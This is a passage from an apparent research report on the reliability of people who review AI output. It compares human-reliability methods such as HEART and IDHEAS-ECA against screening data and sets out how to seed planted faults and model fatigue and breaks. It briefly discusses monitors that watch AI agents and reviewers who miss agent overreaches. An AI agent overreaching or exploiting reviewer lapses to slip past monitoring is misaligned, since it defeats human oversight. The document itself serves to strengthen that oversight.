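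Long outputs are more like mammograms, because the item stays in view and the reader decides when to move on. The mammography results suggest that reviewers would read faster and report fewer problems as a session continues, with a small loss of detection. But checking an argument or a program takes more reasoning than the tasks in those studies, and reviewers may have less control over their pace than it seems. In Faas's workshops, experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The study collected their experiences and was not designed to measure a decline, but it shows how a deadline can make careful reading more like baggage screening.

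Watching a live system is the kind of review closest to a traditional vigilance task. *Underload on the Road*, a review of research on partly automated driving, describes monotonous highways where drivers seldom need to respond. Someone watching a reliable agent may have equally little to do. Chong and Baldwin describe a driving-simulator study by Körber and colleagues in which people who monitored the automation reported more mind-wandering at the end and tended to react more slowly. The 30 percent loss in Greenlee's first experiment is a reason for concern about this kind of work, especially if a harmful action is quick and can't be undone. If the system keeps a log and the action is reversible, a watcher who looks away for a moment can go back and check.

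A reviewer's job depends on how often the agent stops for a human. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, in which 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Most of those systems would have given reviewers a series of short decisions. As agents work for longer without stopping, the reviewer must either watch them live or read a much longer result at the end.

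The same person may do all three jobs in one day. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, but they spend some of that time writing instructions or waiting for the agent to finish. That total could include long periods of continuous review or almost none, so hours of use are a poor measure of time on task.

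## How do established human reliability methods count time on task?

Most established methods multiply the estimated chance of error by a fixed number when someone has worked for a long time or is badly fatigued. For the same session, that number can range from 1.1 to 5 depending on the method. None of these numbers fits both busy airport screening and mammography.

Human reliability analysis is the branch of safety engineering that estimates how often people will fail at particular tasks. An analyst starts with a nominal human error probability (HEP), the chance that a person fails at that type of task on one occasion under ordinary conditions. The analyst then raises it for conditions that make errors more likely, such as poor instructions, time pressure or fatigue. If the task is to spot a faulty item, the HEP is the miss probability. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra count about fifty such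 methods worldwide in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*. The four below are among the best known, and all have a history in the nuclear industry.

### HEART

HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, dates from 1985. It has nine general types of task, each with a nominal HEP, and 38 "error-producing conditions", each with a multiplier. The multiplier is the most that the condition could raise the probability of error. The analyst judges what proportion of this maximum effect applies, from 0 to 1, and then calculates:

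HEP = nominal HEP × product of [(multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1]

The terms for all the conditions that apply are multiplied together. For example, *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) gives time pressure a multiplier of about 11. If the analyst thinks a tenth of the maximum effect applies, the term in brackets is (11 − 1) × 0.1 + 1 = 2, so the chance of error doubles.

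The HEART condition closest to the vigilance decrement is prolonged inactivity, or highly repetitive work with a low mental workload. Its multiplier is usually given as 1.1 for the first half hour and 1.05 for each hour after that. Bell and Williams reviewed the evidence for HEART thirty years after its creation. They don't reprint these figures, but the condition isn't among the six whose multipliers they changed, so the original values still stand.

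Bell and Williams's review supports the multiplier for prolonged repetitive work less strongly than it seems to. They assessed about 25,000 papers, of which only 180 met their standards. They excluded studies that measured only reaction times, which rules out much vigilance research. They also kept a multiplier if new evidence supported it or if no new evidence challenged it, and they don't specify which reason applies to this one.

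Suppose a reviewer's nominal human error probability (HEP) is 6 percent, the full effect of the condition applies, and the reviewer takes no breaks. The usual wording doesn't specify how to combine the factors for the later hours. The calculation below multiplies them, as Bell and Williams do for successive days of lost sleep, and counts part hours in proportion.

| Session | Multiplier | Estimated miss probability |
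|---|---|---|
| Two hours | 1.1 × 1.05^1.5 = 1.18 | 7.1% |
| Eight hours | 1.1 × 1.05^7.5 = 1.59 | 9.5% |

Adding 0.05 for each later hour would give almost the same result for two hours and a multiplier of 1.48 for eight. On either reading, time on task has a minor effect in HEART. The multiplier for age is 1.16 for every ten years, so going from age 25 to 55 would raise a reviewer's likelihood of error about as much as eight hours of monotonous work. The time of day matters more. Bell and Williams estimate that errors are 2.4 times as likely at about three in the morning as at four in the afternoon.

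Bell and Williams also give boredom a multiplier of about 1.4. An analyst who applied both this and the multiplier for repetitive work would get 1.66 for a two-hour session, but might be counting the same problem twice.

### THERP and SPAR-H

THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, is older than HEART. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) is the draft of its main handbook. The tables that analysts usually quote, from the 1983 edition, treat a very low task load as a form of stress that doubles the human error probability (HEP). They also give someone who checks another person's routine work against written material a 10 percent chance of missing an error. These figures are fixed, so they can't show how a checker's performance changes between the fifth minute and the fiftieth.

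SPAR-H, the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis method, is a simpler descendant of THERP. Boring and Blackman explain that it has separate nominal error rates for thinking and for physical actions, which the analyst multiplies by up to eight factors. Fatigue comes under the "fitness for duty" factor, which is usually 1 for a fit person and 5 for someone whose fitness is degraded. If the person is unfit, the analyst treats failure as certain.

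An analyst using SPAR-H must therefore rate a reviewer who has become slightly less attentive after 40 minutes as either unimpaired or five times as likely to fail. The same factor covers illness and the effects of medicine, so it wasn't designed to describe a gradual decline. Its multipliers come largely from THERP, so agreement between the two methods is not independent evidence, and the origin of THERP's own data is unclear.

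### IDHEAS-ECA

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a more detailed method in 2022, NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*. The analyst divides a task into mental functions, including detection, understanding and decision-making. Each function has a base HEP, which depends on how familiar the situation is, how good the information is and how complex the task is. Another 17 factors have weights, which the analyst adds together:

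HEP = base HEP × [1 + sum of (weight − 1)] / recovery factor

The recovery factor has nothing to do with rest. It represents the chance that the crew will notice an error and correct it in time, and it stays at 1 unless the analyst can justify a higher value. These are the weights most relevant to a long review shift:

| Condition | Detection | Understanding | Decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30 minutes of demanding work that needs continuous attention | 2.5 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
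| More than 4 hours of mentally demanding work | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Sleep deprivation | 2 | 1.21 | 1.11 |

A reviewer who had worked for six hours without a break would meet the first two conditions. The chance of a detection failure would be 1 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 3 times the base rate, while the chance of an understanding failure would be 1.65 times its base rate. For someone reading AI output, skimming past a wrong figure would probably be a detection failure, while reading a flawed argument carefully and accepting it would be an understanding failure. The weights therefore imply that long sessions harm detection much more than understanding.

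That may be true, but some of the small weights could reflect a lack of data. The NRC uses 1.1 as a placeholder when there is only qualitative evidence that a condition does harm, and 1.2 when studies have measured harm but their results can't be converted to an error rate. The weight of 1.2 for decision-making after four hours may be one of these placeholders.

The evidence for detection is better. In a draft of the database behind IDHEAS-ECA, Xing and colleagues report that detection errors begin to rise after 20 minutes of sustained attention and roughly double by 40. They recommend that methods treat the effect as gradual, but IDHEAS-ECA applies it in a single step, raising the weight for a reviewer from 1 to 2.5 when the session passes 30 minutes. Most of the relevant data come from outside nuclear plants. Fatigue studies in the plants have mainly asked operators how tired they felt.

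Xing and colleagues also warn that people can adapt to fatigue. They describe an experiment by Fysh on the kind of face matching done at passport control. After 15 to 20 minutes, people made fewer errors on matching pairs of photographs, but about as many as before on mismatched pairs. Xing and colleagues suggest that people directed their remaining attention to the more likely cases. A single multiplier for all errors would not show that only one type of error changed.

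### Adding or multiplying

HEART and SPAR-H multiply the effects of different conditions, while IDHEAS-ECA adds them. For a reviewer who is both late in a session and short of sleep, the NRC's detection weights for continuous attention and sleep deprivation give 3.5 times the base rate if the effects are added and 5 times if they are multiplied.

Xing and colleagues cite an analysis of 31 papers in which multiplying the effects of separate factors tended to overestimate their combined effect, while adding them came close. There are exceptions, including one dataset in their tables. Pilots misread 7 percent of instrument dials in good light under moderate acceleration, 20 percent when only the light was dimmer, and 15 percent when only the acceleration was stronger. With dim light and stronger acceleration together, they misread 45 percent, close to the 43 percent predicted by multiplying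 and far above the 28 percent predicted by adding.

Neither rule could reproduce the result of the NORAD air-defence experiment, in which performance declined with time on task only on the midnight shift. If time on task has no effect by day, its weight is 1, and under either rule a weight of 1 has no effect at night either. An analyst would need a separate weight for time on task at night, which none of these methods provides.

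### How the multipliers compare with field data

The table applies each method's multiplier to the miss rate measured near the start of a session. This tests only the allowance for time on task, not the method's nominal HEP. The airport figures are Meuter and Lacherez's results for screeners under high load. The mammography figures come from Backmann and colleagues' Norwegian study. At the reading speeds they report, 200 cases would take about an hour and a half.

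| | Airport screening under high load, 30 minutes | Norwegian mammography, 200th case |
|---|---|---|
| Measured miss rate near the start | 6% | 11.4% |
| Measured miss rate later | 13% | 15.2% |
| HEART, full multiplier | 6.6% | 13.2% |
| IDHEAS-ECA, detection weight of 2.5 | 15% | 28.5% |
| SPAR-H, degraded fitness | 30% | 57% |

HEART badly underestimates the decline at the airport. Even its estimate for eight hours, 9.5 percent, is lower than the miss rate these screeners reached in 30 minutes. IDHEAS-ECA comes close for the airport but predicts nearly twice as many missed cancers as the Norwegian researchers found. SPAR-H's estimates are far too high for both if the analyst rates the person as degraded, and otherwise it predicts no change.

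The English mammography readers showed no significant change in the share of cancers they detected. If they missed 20 percent at the start, HEART would predict a miss rate of about 24 percent after two hours, well within the range compatible with the English data. The IDHEAS-ECA detection weight of 2.5 would predict 50 percent. The English results are compatible with a miss rate of at most about 37 percent, so that weight is clearly too high for this work.

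HEART's small multiplier therefore seems the better guide to professional inspection when the item stays in view and the pace is manageable. Latscha and colleagues' large airport study, which found only a tiny decline, supports this. The NRC's weight suits fast, demanding work better, but the airport result it matches comes from only the busier half of one airport's records.

HEART's condition for low-workload tasks was arguably never meant for a busy checkpoint, so an analyst might also include time pressure. If a tenth of the maximum effect of time pressure applied, the estimate for 30 minutes would be 6% × 1.1 × 2 = 13.2 percent, almost exactly the observed figure. But time pressure would double the misses from the first minute, whereas the screeners under high load started at 6 percent and got worse later. Because the analyst chooses how much of the maximum effect applies, HEART can match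 many results after the fact, so a close match is weak evidence that it would have predicted them.

Analysts using IDHEAS-ECA face a similar choice when setting the base HEP for detection. The rate is 0.1 percent for a task that needs sustained attention, 5 percent when a person must actively search because no alarm or instruction points to the problem, and 10 percent when finding it depends entirely on experience. Reviewing AI output could reasonably fit any of these descriptions. The choice can change the estimate a hundredfold, while more than half an hour of continuous work changes it by a factor of 2.5. A review team would therefore improve its estimate far more by measuring how many faults people miss when fresh than by refining the allowance for fatigue.

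### Where the methods fit review work badly

These methods mostly describe plant operators who respond to alarms, read instruments and follow procedures. *The SPAR H human reliability analysis method*, by Gertman, Blackman and colleagues, covers the actions and decisions of operators and crews after events that could lead to an accident. HEART is used more widely, including in healthcare and rail, but it too gives a single probability of failure for each task.

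Such tasks often have very small error probabilities, so multiplying them is safe. Reviewers' error rates can be much larger. In Yan's experiment, the people who judged every action let through about 40 percent of the overreaches. With a multiplier of 2.5, they would catch none after half an hour.

Many reviewers also work alone, but the human error data behind IDHEAS-ECA come from people who check their own work or have a colleague check it. If peer checking is missing or ineffective, the NRC gives detection a weight of 10, four times the weight for prolonged attention. By these weights, adding a second reviewer would prevent many more misses than improving the break schedule. Xing and colleagues cite research on airport security and medical diagnosis in which an independent check by a second person worked better than having the same person check twice.

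Some work in the nuclear industry resembles reviewing AI output. Examiners check recorded ultrasonic scans of plant components for flaws, and at the Shearon Harris and Palisades plants in the United States they missed flaws that were present in the data. According to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, investigators suspected long work hours among other causes. The laboratory suggests that two people read the data independently, in a quiet room, and that examiners finish each interpretation without interruption. Reviewers of AI output could follow that last suggestion and still rest by taking breaks between items.

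An HEP for missed faults also leaves out false alarms, so it would reflect little or none of the fall in recalls, which was the clearest change among the English mammography readers.

None of the factors described here has a rule for how much a rest restores, which is their most serious omission for planning a shift. An analyst could restart HEART's clock after each break, so that eight hours of work in half-hour blocks had a multiplier of 1.1 instead of 1.59. But nothing in the multiplier indicates whether a two-minute break is enough. With IDHEAS-ECA, a reviewer who stopped every 31 minutes would reach the weight of 2.5 in every block, while one who stopped every 29 minutes would never reach it, although no evidence suggests that two more minutes of work make so much difference.

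### Are they good enough for ranking risks?

The usual defence is that analysts use these methods to rank risks and find the tasks that need attention, so the probabilities don't have to be exact. Bell and Williams argue that any doubts about HEART's conditions concern the size of their effects, not whether they matter or which matter more. They cite validation studies in which HEART's estimates broadly agreed with known data. In a plant where some errors are a thousand times as likely as others, analysts can still rank the tasks in roughly the right order with estimates that are wrong by a factor of two.

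This defence is good for a survey of a whole plant, but less convincing for a manager choosing between 30-minute and 60-minute review sessions, because the task is the same in both and only the time factor differs. The manager would learn from HEART only that the longer session is slightly worse, and its estimate of the difference could easily be too small for fast work.

The methods also rank time on task differently relative to night work and fatigue. In HEART, working at three in the morning matters much more than two hours of repetitive work. In IDHEAS-ECA, more than half an hour of continuous attention has a detection weight of 2.5, compared with 2 for sleep deprivation and 1.25 for physical stress or fatigue, a category that includes disrupted sleep cycles. A team would probably change its night shifts first if it used HEART, but shorten its sessions first if it used IDHEAS-ECA.

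The NRC is still revising its method. In January 2025, it released the final version of the database, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2025), and a memo from NRC (2025) announced a report in which a working group of analysts recommended improvements to IDHEAS-ECA. Until a method has been tested on people who review text, its multipliers are better suited to a sensitivity check than a forecast. A team could calculate its expected misses with multipliers of 1.1 and 2.5. The disagreement between the methods would not matter if both results led to the same staffing decision.

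## How can a review team measure its own decline?

A review team can add outputs with known faults to its normal queue and count how many its reviewers miss early and late in a session. This method, called seeding, gives a miss rate that the team can't calculate from ordinary records, because nobody knows how many real faults the reviewers let through.

Airports have long relied on seeding, but there is little evidence that people who review AI output use it. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) recommend it to policymakers as a way to measure how well staff at AI companies still check the work of AI agents. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has already seeded failures to test the automated monitors that watch these agents. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers who come after the monitors.

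### How airports seed threats

Threat image projection is airport software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that airports use it on 1 to 4 percent of bags. When a screener suspects a threat and presses a button, the system immediately shows whether the threat was a projection. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it, since the bag could also contain a real threat. The system records every projection as a hit or a miss, and the airport calculates each screener's hit rate. In the European Union, screeners whose rate falls below a threshold must take extra training.

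Buser's team analysed 1.2 million seeded images shown to 728 screeners over four years to find out how many images it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones. About 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. As average hit rates rose towards 90 percent, the number needed rose to 189, because most screeners now scored near the top. Hit rates may have risen because screeners became more skilled or because they came to recognise the stored images.

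A hundred images are enough to rank screeners roughly, but too few to detect a modest decline. A screener who catches 80 percent of threats on average will usually score between 72 and 88 percent on 100 images, just by chance.

The hit rate for seeded images also overstates how well screeners detect real threats. The airport ran covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79 percent of these items, a lower rate than for seeded images. Screeners who did well on one measure tended to do well on the other, so Buser and colleagues consider the seeded hit rate valid for comparing people or periods, but not for estimating how many real threats get through.

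### What must change for AI outputs

Seeded faults need to look like the AI system's own. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 airport images and found that threats lying at an odd angle to the other contents were easier to spot. Without these threats, the airport's miss rate would have been about 12.8 percent instead of 11.7. The choice of bag mattered more, since the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower when the researchers left out the simplest bags. A review team that seeds faults only in short, tidy outputs could similarly overestimate how many faults its reviewers catch.

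Planting an error by editing an output by hand may leave traces, such as a change of style or a total that no longer adds up. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, suggest instructing the AI system itself to make a convincing mistake. Removing information can also create a realistic error. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors planted in psychology papers and reports that good errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. In a summary, that might mean removing an important exception.

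Someone should check each planted fault before reviewers see it. *Tampered ML* (2026) showed people an original experiment design beside a version with a planted flaw and asked which was sounder. It then revealed the flaw and asked them whether it was fair and consequential. A review team could do the same with colleagues who won't take part in the test. The team could also make harmless edits to some acceptable outputs, so that reviewers can't spot the faults just by looking for signs of editing. These outputs would also provide a count of false alarms, which the airport data lacked.

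Planted errors must vary in difficulty, and the mix must be the same early and late in the session. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 29 percent of planted errors when the rating was off by two points and 55 percent when it was off by four. If the subtler errors came late in a session, the catch rate would fall even if the reviewers hadn't changed. Labelling errors as subtle, clear or blatant helps, but *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) warns that such labels may not mean the same thing for different types of error, so the team should balance both types and labels across the session.

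Reviewers also shouldn't see the same seeded item twice. The airport in Buser's study had about 1,000 stored images for each type of machine and replaced at least a tenth of them every year. Seeded text may need replacing much more often, since a reviewer could easily remember a strange answer and mention it to a colleague.

No seeded fault may reach a customer or a live system. The software has to block the faulty item whatever the reviewer decides, then return the original output to the queue, because nobody has reviewed it yet. If the fault is in an agent's proposed action, pressing "approve" must not carry out the action. Hunter and colleagues suggest letting staff suspend the tests in an emergency, and using a separate training environment if seeding faults in real work would always be too dangerous. Reviewers may behave differently in training, so the results would be less realistic.

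### Comparing early and late work fairly

For each item, the team should record the reviewer, the session, the decision, the event rate, and the minutes and number of items since the last break. It also needs to decide in advance how long a pause must be to count as a break. The team should record both minutes and items because it isn't clear which matters more. If everyone works at the same steady pace, the two rise together and no analysis can separate their effects.

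A computer should shuffle the queue and choose where the seeded items go. Otherwise urgent or suspicious outputs may come first, or reviewers may leave the hardest ones until the end. If the order can't change, as with the steps of one agent's task, the team can still randomise the positions of the seeded faults.

Sessions of different lengths can produce a false trend. Suppose half of the reviewers miss 20 percent of faults and stop after 30 minutes, while the others miss 10 percent and work for an hour. Even if no one's accuracy changes, the team's miss rate falls from 15 percent in the first half hour to 10 percent in the second. If the reviewers who continued got worse, from 10 to 15 percent, the team's miss rate would stay at 15 percent and hide their decline.

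*Computational Social Scientist Beware* (Lerman, 2017) gives two real examples of trends that reversed when sessions of the same length were compared. On the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, askers seemed more likely to accept answers written later in a session, but within sessions of the same length they were less likely to accept them. Facebook users seemed to slow down as they read, but within sessions of the same length they sped up. *Understanding Short-term Changes in Online Activity Sessions* (Kooti, Subbian and colleagues, 2017) found that long Facebook sessions already differed from short ones in the first minute.

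Lerman also describes a simple check. The team shuffles the order of the results within each session, which removes any real effect of time. If a trend remains when the sessions are combined, it comes from the mix of sessions, not from the reviewers getting better or worse.

It is better to compare sessions by planned length than by actual length, because the reviewers who complete a full hour are those who felt able to continue. The team can randomly assign each session 30 or 60 minutes beforehand and keep it in that group even if the reviewer stops early. The team still won't know how reviewers who stopped would have done later, so it should also report how many stopped and why.

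### A model for the results

A logistic regression can use all of this information at once:

log-odds of a miss = a + b₁ × minutes + b₂ × rate + b₃ × (minutes × rate) + b₄ × difficulty + reviewer + session

The log-odds are ln[p / (1 − p)], where p is the miss probability. Using them keeps the model from predicting a probability above 100 percent. b₃ is the interaction between time and event rate. If it is positive, misses rise faster over the session when items come quickly, as happened with airport screeners. A model without this term would average busy and quiet periods together and might not describe either one accurately. The event rate should come from the arriving workload or an assigned pace, not from the reviewer's own speed.

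The last two terms allow some reviewers and some sessions to have more misses throughout. Buser and colleagues used a similar model in their field study of longer screening sessions, and also allowed for the time of day and the date. Differences between screeners accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in hits and differences between sessions for about 3 percent. Time on task, workload and the other measured factors together accounted for less than 2 percent.

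That model let screeners start at different levels but assumed they all declined at the same rate. A team with enough data should let the rate of decline vary between reviewers too, since two or three people could be responsible for most of an average decline.

### How many seeded items are enough?

Suppose the team wants to detect a rise in the miss rate from 10 percent in the first half hour to 15 percent in the second. It wants an 80 percent chance of finding the rise if it is real, using the usual 5 percent significance level. The number of seeded items needed in each half hour, or time band, is approximately:

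n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.15, this is 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 seeded items in each band. If 2 percent of items are seeded, reviewers must judge about 34,000 items in each band. The table shows how the required number varies with the size of the change and the starting level.

| Miss rate, early to late | Seeded items per band | Items reviewed per band at 2% seeding |
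|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 200 | 10,000 |
| 10% to 15% | 680 | 34,000 |
| 10% to 12% | 3,800 | 190,000 |
| 40% to 45% | 1,500 | 76,000 |

Reviewing 34,000 items per band is realistic only for some kinds of work. Ten people who each judge two short items a minute, in four one-hour sessions a day, would finish both bands in about 14 working days. If each item took ten minutes to read, the same team would need more than a year. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff review about 50 agent transcripts a week. At 2 percent seeding, that is one seeded transcript a week, so the 1,360 needed for both bands would take 26 years. A team that reviews so few items would have to run separate test sessions with many more faults, or accept that it could detect only a very large decline.

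If ten reviewers pool their results, each needs to judge only 6,800 of the 68,000 items that one person would have to judge alone. The pooled result measures the team's average and gives little information about any one member.

Fitting a trend can also reduce the number of seeded items needed, because it uses the exact minute at which each one appeared. If misses rise steadily over the hour, fitting a straight line takes roughly 1,020 seeded items, about a quarter fewer than the 1,360 needed to compare the two halves. If most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, as in many laboratory studies, a straight line will fit it poorly.

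The formula also holds only if results are independent, but results from the same reviewer tend to be alike. If different people worked the early and late bands, the team would have to multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of seeded items per reviewer and ρ is the share of variation due to differences between reviewers. With 20 items each and a ρ of 0.10, close to the figure for Buser's screeners, the multiplier is 2.9, and each band needs about 2,000 seeded items.

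If every reviewer works both bands, the team avoids most of this problem because it can compare each person's late results with their own early ones. The analysis must still account for the repeated measurements, as the model above does. If some reviewers decline much more than others, the team may still need more than 680 items per band, and a short pilot would help it find out.

### Why not measure speed, approvals or tiredness?

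Speed, approval rates and self-rated fatigue are much easier to collect than results from seeded faults, but none of them measures how many faults reviewers miss. Buser's screeners sped up at every workload, but their hits fell significantly only under high load, so a manager who watched only speed would have inferred a problem in every condition. Changes in speed are also hard to interpret because practice makes people faster, while radiologists slowed down after a night shift.

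The approval rate barely changes when reviewers miss more faults, because faults are rare. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are faulty and the miss rate rises from 10 to 15 percent, reviewers approve two or three more outputs, and the approval rate rises by a quarter of a percentage point. If false alarms in the same batch fall from 5 to 4 percent of acceptable outputs, which is an improvement as long as misses stay the same, the approval rate rises by almost a full point.

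Self-rated fatigue helps decide when someone needs a break, but it is a poor guide to detection performance. Buser's long-session group reported no extra distress and felt more engaged, even though their performance declined under high load. They filled in the questionnaire only once every three weeks, so it could hardly have tracked a decline within a session. Reviewers may also hesitate to admit they are tired if they think it will count against them.

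### How seeding changes the reviewers

Seeding makes faults more common, which weakens the prevalence effect. The reviewer in the earlier example has a d′ of 2.93 and tries to make as few errors as possible. If seeding raises the share of faulty outputs from 1 to 3 percent, this reviewer's expected miss rate falls from 54 to 39 percent. The benefit lasts only while seeding continues, so a team that seeds for a month and then stops can't assume that the measured miss rate still applies.

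Reviewers who suspect a test may also take more care, which is one reason Pistillo and colleagues expect seeded tests to overstate real detection. If the extra care improved detection equally throughout a shift, it would have little effect on the measured decline. But if reviewers can still spot a planted fault when they are too tired to follow a difficult argument, seeded tests will understate the decline.

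Immediate feedback is harder to allow for. A message such as "you missed a planted fault" interrupts the session and may revive the reviewer, much as the telephone call revived Norman Mackworth's observers. The team would then be measuring sessions with a small intervention after every planted fault. Waiting until the end of the session gives a cleaner measurement but loses a benefit that airports value. Giving immediate feedback in a random half of sessions would show how much difference it makes.

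Hunter and colleagues warn that people may over-correct after a test and start rejecting good AI output, or become anxious about being tricked. They recommend a debriefing after each test. Because reviewers may over-correct, the team should track false alarms as well as misses.

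## How should breaks and shift length enter a reliability estimate?

A reliability estimate should let the miss probability change during the shift and average it over the items people review. A break lowers the miss rate towards that of a fresh reviewer, while long hours add a slower rise that breaks don't remove. The arithmetic is easy, but it needs a rule for how much a break lowers the miss rate. Nobody has measured this for people who review AI output, and it can change the estimate more than the length of the work block does.

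### Building the estimate

The estimate needs four inputs:

1. The fresh miss probability is the share of faults a rested reviewer misses in the first few minutes of work. Seeded faults are the best way to measure it.
2. A curve gives the miss probability for each minute since the last break.
3. A recovery rule gives the point on the curve where the reviewer restarts after a break. With full recovery, the reviewer restarts at minute zero. With half recovery, someone who has worked for 40 minutes restarts as if they had worked for 20.
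4. A duty factor raises the whole curve as the hours on duty add up. A short break does not reset it.

The duty factor should multiply the odds of a miss, p / (1 − p), so the result can't exceed 100 percent. If a reviewer misses 60 percent of faults, the odds are 1.5. Doubling them gives 3, or a 75 percent chance of a miss. At low miss rates, it matters less whether the factor multiplies the odds or the probability, since doubling the odds turns 10 percent into 18 percent instead of 20.

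The last step is to average over the items:

average miss probability = (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

Here n₁ is the number of items reviewed in the first minute, p₁ is the miss probability in that minute, and so on for later minutes. Averaging the miss probabilities over minutes gives the same result only if the reviewer works at a steady pace. A reviewer who speeds up handles more items late in the block, when misses are more likely.

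### A hypothetical shift

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a reviewer misses 10 percent of faults for the first 20 minutes after a break. The miss rate then rises linearly to 20 percent at 60 minutes and stays there. Every break lasts ten minutes and fully restores the reviewer.

In a 60-minute block, the reviewer misses 10 percent for 20 minutes and an average of 15 percent for the other 40. The block average is (20 × 10 + 40 × 15) / 60, or 13.3 percent. The last column of the table shows how long the reviewer could spend on each item if they had to finish 480 items in eight hours.

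| Work block | Average misses | Share of shift left for review | Time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 10.0% | 67% | 40 s |
| 30 minutes | 10.4% | 75% | 45 s |
| 60 minutes | 13.3% | 86% | 51 s |
| 120 minutes | 16.7% | 92% | 55 s |

Most of the benefit comes from shortening the block to 30 minutes. Going from 60 minutes to 30 lowers the miss rate by 2.9 percentage points and leaves about six fewer seconds for each item. Going from 30 to 20 removes another five seconds per item and lowers the miss rate by only another 0.4 points.

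If a manager adds breaks without reducing the quota, reviewers have less time for each item, and hurrying could cause more misses than the breaks prevent. If reading an item in 45 seconds instead of 51 raises misses by more than about three points, the reviewer does better with 60-minute blocks. This is a realistic worry, because airport screeners' hits fell most when they had many images to get through.

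If the reviewer instead keeps a steady pace, breaks reduce the number of items finished. Suppose the queue would fill the whole shift without breaks, and the items nobody reaches go out unreviewed. With 20-minute blocks, the reviewer sees two-thirds of the items and catches 90 percent of their faults, which is 60 percent of all faults in the queue. With 120-minute blocks, the reviewer sees 92 percent of the items and catches 83 percent of their faults, or 77 percent of the total. Frequent breaks therefore make sense only if the remaining items can wait or someone else can review them. To cover the same queue at the same pace, a team on 20-minute blocks would need 38 percent more reviewers than a team on 120-minute blocks.

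### A flat curve and a weaker break

The result depends heavily on the assumption that misses double within an hour. In breast screening they rise much more slowly, if they rise at all. If the miss rate stays constant throughout a shift, it is the same under every schedule, and breaks only use up time.

The result also depends on the reviewer recovering fully during each break. If a ten-minute break moves the reviewer only halfway back to the start of the curve, then with 30-minute blocks the second block starts at minute 15 and ends at minute 45. The next break takes the reviewer back to minute 22.5. After several breaks, each block runs from about minute 30 to minute 60, where the average miss rate is 16.3 percent.

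| Work block | Full recovery | Half recovery, after several blocks | Flat curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 10.0% | 12.5% | 10% |
| 30 minutes | 10.4% | 16.3% | 10% |
| 60 minutes | 13.3% | 20.0% | 10% |
| 120 minutes | 16.7% | 20.0% | 10% |

For a team on 30-minute blocks, weaker recovery raises misses by about six points, twice as much as doubling the block length would. With half recovery, shortening blocks from 120 minutes to 60 doesn't reduce misses in the long run, because the reviewer is on the flat top of the curve either way. Shortening them from 60 minutes to 20 reduces misses by 7.5 points instead of 3.3. Less effective breaks can therefore be a reason to schedule more of them, as long as they provide some recovery.

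### One published recovery rule

Few reliability methods include a rule for recovery. One that does is SHERPA, a computer simulation of a factory worker's shift, and *A model for break scheduling assessment in manufacturing systems* applies it to breaks. After a break of b hours, SHERPA multiplies the time already worked by e^(−ωb), where ω is the recovery rate. Its slow, medium and fast rates for desk work are 2.76, 4.61 and 13.82, so a ten-minute break leaves 63, 46 or 10 percent of the time already worked. Half recovery in the table above is therefore close to SHERPA's medium rate.

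These recovery rates are assumptions, and the paper reports no experiment that measured them. They assume that a desk worker needs 50, 30 or 10 minutes to remove nine-tenths of the accumulated time. The choice of rate greatly affects the results. In a simulated eight-hour assembly shift, the average error probability was about 18 percent without breaks. With 20 minutes of rest and fast recovery, it was 11.4 percent with one break and 9.3 percent with four short ones. With slow recovery, splitting the rest made no useful difference (12.9 percent with one break and 13.0 percent with four).

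The most profitable schedule also depended on how fast the worker recovered. When the factory could repair 60 percent of the faulty items, a worker who recovered slowly made the most money with no breaks, while one who recovered fast did best with several short ones. A review team's costs are different, since nobody repairs a fault that has already reached a customer. But the example shows that the recovery rate assumed in a model can easily determine which schedule comes out best.

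SHERPA's error curve also rises too slowly to describe a vigilance decrement. For a complex task that needs skill and comprehension, its formula gives an error probability of about 13 percent at the start, 12 percent after an hour and 28 percent after eight hours. Because the probability falls during the first hour, the model can't be used to judge whether people need a break after 30 minutes. Its curve is more like the duty factor. According to the paper, the model needs more tests to validate and calibrate it. *An enhanced SHERPA (E-SHERPA) method for human reliability analysis in railway engineering* (2021) adapts the same approach to railway work.

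### Adding hours on duty

Injury records suggest how the duty factor should change over a shift. Folkard and Lombardi (2006), in *Modeling the Impact of the Components of Long Work Hours on Injuries*, averaged four sets of data on risk by hour of the shift. Risk was slightly higher from the second hour to the fifth, then fell back, and later climbed increasingly steeply. They conclude that average risk differs little among shifts of about four to nine hours. A reasonable duty factor might therefore stay at 1 for the first eight hours and rise after that.

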